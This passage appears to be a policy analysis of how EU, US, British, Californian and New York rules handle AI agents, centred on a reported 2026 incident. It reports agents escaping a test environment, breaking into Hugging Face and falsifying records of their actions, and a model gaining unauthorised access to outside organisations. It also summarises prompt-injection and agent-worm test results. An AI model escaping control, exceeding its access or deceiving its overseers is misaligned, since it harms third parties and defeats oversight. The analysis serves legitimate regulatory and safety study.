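The European Commission has issued no separate guidelines on agents. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines up to August, and none is specifically about agents. The Commission states in its answers to common questions that the existing rules for models and systems cover agents, which are not a legal category of their own. In an April 2026 version of those answers, it called its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

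### The July 2026 incidents

The first serious test of these powers came from OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and from Anthropic's tests, in which a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

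In September, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise this publicly in connection with particular incidents. On 9 October, the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the companies had voluntarily provided documents that the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape, which matters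 for groups of agents as well as single ones. By early December, no fine or finding of a breach had become public.

The Act may not apply to the Hugging Face attack at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty because it happened during an internal test of an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes the same point about the model that carried out most of the attack.

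There are arguments on the other side. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not fit that definition well. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

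The best argument for applying the Act is that about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. If that model was on the EU market when the attack took place, the exemption for unreleased models did not cover it, and OpenAI had duties for at least the agents that used it. But a case limited to those agents would leave out most of what happened.

Even if the reporting duty did apply, the deadlines might have made little difference. OpenAI disclosed the attack a day after linking its agents to it, within the five days allowed for a serious breach, but by then the attack had been over for a week. Reports of the warning signs in May and June could have helped more, but the Code sets no deadline for reporting near misses and only requires developers to consider them when they reassess their risks.

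### Three companies, one crash

The Act's limits are clearer in a case where the models have been released and none has escaped. Suppose three investment firms each build a trading agent on a different developer's model, and all three developers have followed the Code. A false report that a large bank is failing appears online. The first agent sells the bank's bonds. The other two detect the fall in price, treat it as confirmation of the report and sell too, which leads the first to sell more. Within 20 minutes the bonds lose a third of their value, and the exchange halts trading. The price recovers the next day, but a pension fund that sold at the bottom has lost €200 million.

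| Party | What it had to assess | What it has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Each model developer | Systemic risks from its own model | A serious incident, once it learns that its model played a part |
| Each investment firm | Its own trading system, under financial rules | Whatever financial rules require |
| The exchange | Its ability to handle stress and halt trading, under financial rules | Whatever financial rules require |
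| Nobody | How these three agents behave together | The whole chain of events |

The firms probably had no duty under the AI Act to assess this risk, because trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The developers did have to consider how their models interact with other AI systems. But each could reasonably have decided that a market crash was not a systemic risk under EU law, because such a crash isn't specific to advanced capabilities. For example, programs that followed simple rules helped cause the 2010 flash crash.

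A developer that wanted to test for the problem anyway could have paid for access to the other two models, but it could not have obtained the firms' instructions, data or trading limits, which might determine whether the agents sold together. Only the exchange has rules that bind all three agents, but the AI Act does not require it to test them.

It is also unclear whether anyone would have to report the crash to the AI Office. The exchange may count as critical infrastructure, but trading resumed the next day, so the disruption was not irreversible. The pension fund's €200 million loss might count as serious harm to property, although the definition doesn't mention purely financial losses. If it does count, each developer has 15 days to report it after learning that its model was involved. The firms would probably find out first, since they have the trading records. A developer might see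 only a series of requests to its model, or nothing if the firm runs a downloaded copy.

At best, the AI Office would receive three separate reports, each about one model. It could then demand more information and, with access to all three models, try to reproduce the crash. It would need help from the firms' financial regulators, possibly in three countries, to get the agents' instructions and trades. If one developer also owned one of the firms, the AI Office might supervise that firm's agent as well, unless the exception for sectors with their own regulators applied. It would still not supervise the other two agents.

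### Whether to regulate the model

The best case for the EU's approach builds on the reason companies give for starting with the model: a developer controls its model but not the agents that model interacts with. The developer also knows how it trained the model and can test versions without safeguards. The approach is practical for regulators too, because a few dozen officials can supervise 15 developers but not every company that uses an agent. CSET argues that the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice.

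The most serious objection is that better compliance would not have prevented the three-company crash. Each developer could have tested its own model twice as thoroughly without learning anything about how the three agents would react to one another. This is a practical consequence of the proof that a system can be unsafe even when each of its components is safe. The rules' focus on capabilities also leaves out some of the agents most likely to fail together, because weaker models can be easier to infect or mislead.

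Küsters objects that developers test their models' most dangerous capabilities before release, when the research exemption is most likely to apply. Küsters points out that aviation investigators cover test flights as well as certified ones, and wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report serious incidents during testing. This relatively small change would have covered the Hugging Face attack but would not address the crash.

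The case for regulating developers is convincing, but it is no reason to leave combinations of models untested. The Commission could start testing them without a new law. It can already obtain access to models, and its scientific panel can alert it to systemic risks, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The Code also encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. The Commission could use these arrangements to run agents from several leading developers in one simulated market and publish how often they all sold at once. The test's usefulness would depend on how accurately the Commission guessed the instructions real firms give their agents.

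## Rules and testing outside the European Union

The European Commission can impose duties on AI developers and test their models. Elsewhere, different bodies usually hold these two powers. California can fine a large developer that fails to report a serious incident, but it has no testing laboratory. Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled testers but cannot require a company to hand over a model. The US federal government officially relies on voluntary testing, although in June 2026 it showed that it could take a model off the market.

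### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose, receive it.

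The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed licensing by order in any case, because that would need an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

Like the EU's threshold, the benchmark applies to single models, however many agents run on them. Two other parts of the order are more relevant to network-level risk. The first creates a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which repairs go out first. Better coordination could prevent some shared failures. According to the director of national intelligence, a hurried repair caused the NSA's own outage in November. The second part instructs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. This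 applies more clearly to a hacker who directs agents than to the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI ordered.

Outsiders cannot check how the White House's framework for testing AI models works. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had finalised the framework in August without publishing it. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release any.

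### Licensing in practice

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. A company that cannot check every user's nationality has little choice but to withdraw the model from everyone, and the public lost access until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely after the administration gave its approval in July.

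Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although none would alone. It says the government now sets the standards for a model, decides who sees it early and controls when the public gets it. It also says OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for Lawfare, applies the same label and asks which models the secret framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. If it does, foreign testers such as Britain's could lose early access.

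The criticism comes from both left and right. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank, and the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the order as creating an involuntary approval system.

The comparison is persuasive about the pressure on companies, though the only evidence about OpenAI's motives is the timing. It is less accurate about procedure, because a licensing authority normally publishes its criteria and applies them before a product goes on sale. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic arbitrary because it came after release and apparently followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) rather than a formal test against an agreed threshold.

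The withdrawal was also a common shock, because every business that had built a product on Fable lost the model at the same time, as it would have in a major outage. A government that can withdraw a model needs to know how many hospitals, banks and utilities depend on it, but the order doesn't require anyone to find out. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and review by the courts. It would be sensible to add a test of what would fail when a model becomes unavailable.

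### Federal work on agent security

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute NIST, does most of the U.S. federal government's public testing of AI. Companies take part voluntarily. According to the James Madison Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered CAISI models before release since 2024, and many other leading laboratories later agreed to do the same.

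Some of its most useful work concerns prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking. In January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The strongest attack in an existing benchmark succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for new attacks that red teamers from the American and British institutes developed for that model. When the testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57% to 80%.

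A platform operator that used the 11% result as the chance of infection would expect an agent worm to die out if each affected agent reached five others. The reproduction number would be 5 × 0.11, or 0.55, which is below the 1 needed to keep spreading. With the adapted attack, it would be 5 × 0.81, or about 4, if every hijacked agent forwarded the message. The experiment didn't measure forwarding, so 4 is an upper limit.

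CAISI has since tested finished products. When it red-teamed ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it combined two ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents running on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the leading American models it tested. As an American agency, CAISI has an interest in finding fault with a Chinese model, but the AgentWorm trials also found large differences between models.

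In each of these tests, the attack targeted a single agent. CAISI began to look beyond single agents in early 2026. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, asked the public for information on securing agents, and arranged listening sessions on barriers to adoption, according to the law firm Pillsbury. CAISI asked, among other things, which threats affect multi-agent systems but not single agents. The initiative also covers how agents from different developers can work together and identify themselves. Any resulting standards will be voluntary, though large customers, including the government, could require them in contracts.

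### What California and New York require

The most important binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers in this group with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

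As enacted, the law defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
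- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by a loss of control or by theft of a model's weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is hurt. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

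The law excludes combined harm only where the model did not contribute materially, so harm caused by several companies' agents can qualify, but only if it is of a listed kind.

| Event | Would a developer have to report it under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Agents from three companies steal data worth $1.2 billion in one unsupervised attack | Yes, if its model contributed materially and the thefts count as a single incident |
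| Three companies' trading agents cause a market crash | Probably not, because selling bonds is not on the list, however large the loss |
| Pricing agents from several companies form a cartel | Probably not, because price-fixing is not one of the listed crimes |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Possibly, as deception of the developer |

These answers are readings of the text, which no court has yet interpreted. In the first case, each developer might see only $400 million of the damage and wrongly conclude that the incident was too small to report. In the last, nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, but agents falsified records of their actions, and OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking rather than deception. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so the public can't find out from the state whether OpenAI filed one. From 2027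 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year. If several developers report parts of the same event, this office may be the first to see those reports together.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act largely uses California's definitions. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

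The version that legislators first passed in June 2025 suited agents better in one respect. It counted a model's autonomous behavior as a safety incident if no user had requested it and it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. Under that wording, any duty to report the Hugging Face attack would not have depended on whether the agents had deceived anyone. The definition would still not have covered harm by agents that each did what their users asked, like the three trading agents. Neither law requires a developer to test its model with other companies' agents.

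### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older bodies of law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. Public nuisance law covers harm to rights that a whole community shares, and Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. The complaint's first page does not list SB 53, though a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

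Much of the case depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen. Bonta rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert, which strongly supports his claim. The record conflicts on how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert on 19 July that led to the discovery.

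The complaint also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The others may be less serious, but outsiders can't tell without details, which Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding. The complaint describes the company's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). Separately, 15 states have demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

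OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also pointed to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general. The presence of the same problem at other laboratories may be relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but it also suggests that the danger was well known. No ruling on the claims had become public by early December.

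Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to fine each defendant up to $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control, the two defendants would together pay at most 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled customers, the maximum would be $5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than a fine of either size.

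The case is a useful test of liability for a group of agents because Bonta doesn't have to prove which of the 700 agents caused the harm. One company trained the models, launched the agents and ran the service they used to communicate. A win for California would give developers a strong reason to control their own test environments, but it would settle little about agents with different owners. In the three-company crash, no single firm ran the environment, and each could argue that it could not have foreseen what the other two agents would do.

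### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's technology department. It tests whether leading models can help with chemical and biological weapons, hack, or carry out long tasks without supervision. It also tests how easily attackers can get past the models' safeguards. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tried to break. Other governments and companies use Inspect, its free software for running such evaluations.

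AISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. It can't demand access to a model, require a developer to fix what it finds or delay a release. Companies that cooperate get free expert testing and some public credibility, but they can limit what testers see and how long they have to test. METR's investigation at OpenAI had similar limits. A tester that might lose access also has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, even if nobody asks it to be.

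Only a small part of AISI's published work deals with groups of agents. Its research on AI control is closely related, because it studies whether a weaker, trusted model can supervise a stronger agent that may be trying to sabotage its task. The two systems interact and might collude, although both belong to one organisation. AISI has also funded outside research on systemic AI safety, opening a first round of £4 million for about 20 projects in 2024.

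In 2025, AISI and the security company Gray Swan held a public competition to attack agents based on 22 models in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them, or about 3%, made an agent break its rules. Most agents broke their rules within 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so using models from several suppliers may protect a platform from a worm less than its operator expects. The attackers were people rather than other agents, so the results can't show whether an attack would spread from one agent to another.

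### Joint tests and international promises

National institutes also test agents together. Their third joint exercise, in 2025, involved Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The teams ran open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks, and ran the fraud and leak tests in several languages.

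The main purpose of the joint exercise was to find out how to test agents consistently, not to rank models. Small choices, such as how many attempts an agent gets and how much text it may produce, could change the results, so two institutes that chose different settings could disagree about the same agent. Automated judges were also unreliable enough that people had to read transcripts to see whether an agent had failed to do harm because it refused or because it used a tool incorrectly. Several countries took part, but each agent worked alone, so the exercise did not test how agents interact. A test of interacting agents would involve more of these choices, because each agent has its own settings.

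Singapore's advice goes further. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, recommends that organisations limit what agents can access, make particular people accountable for them, build in technical controls and inform users. It advises testing agents both individually and together, to catch problems that appear only when they interact. Single-model evaluations don't include this joint testing. But the framework is voluntary, and a company that follows it can test only the agents it has access to. The same limit on access applies to the second and third tiers in the study that Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government.

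The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026, addresses information sharing between companies. According to The Next Web, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

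Shared alerts could be valuable even without deadlines. If OpenAI had warned other testers in June about its agents' message board, AISI might have looked for messages left by agents in its own July test. But a company has to recognise a problem before it can warn others. If alerts cover only serious incidents, a strange message board that has not yet hurt anyone might also not qualify. The promise would help most if signatories shared reports of near misses, as airlines do.

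### Who could test a network of several companies' agents

No body outside the EU has everything needed to test a network of AI agents: models from several developers, realistic instructions and tools from the firms that use those models, and a contained environment where the agents can interact.

| Body | What it could contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Access to several developers' models, experience of attacking agents | Power to compel developers or the firms that use their models |
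| AISI | Access to several developers' models, evaluation software | The same power |
| Joint network of institutes | Shared methods and testers from several countries | Its own legal powers, and access to deployed agents |
| California and New York | Binding reporting rules, power to sue | A programme for testing agents |
| Singapore's authorities | Advice on testing agents together, experience of leading joint tests | A requirement that companies follow the advice |
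| Signatories of the Paris Call | Warnings from several companies | A common testing body |

By early December 2026, none of these bodies had published a test of a network of agents belonging to several companies. CAISI and AISI are best placed to start, because both already work with rival developers and could build the network themselves. With models from five developers, they could run five groups that each use one model and ten that each mix two, and compare how far the same worm spreads in each. AI Village, a public experiment, has already had agents from several companies work together, so there is no technical reason to wait. The firms' instructions and data are harder to get, but financial regulators can require the firms they supervise to provide them.
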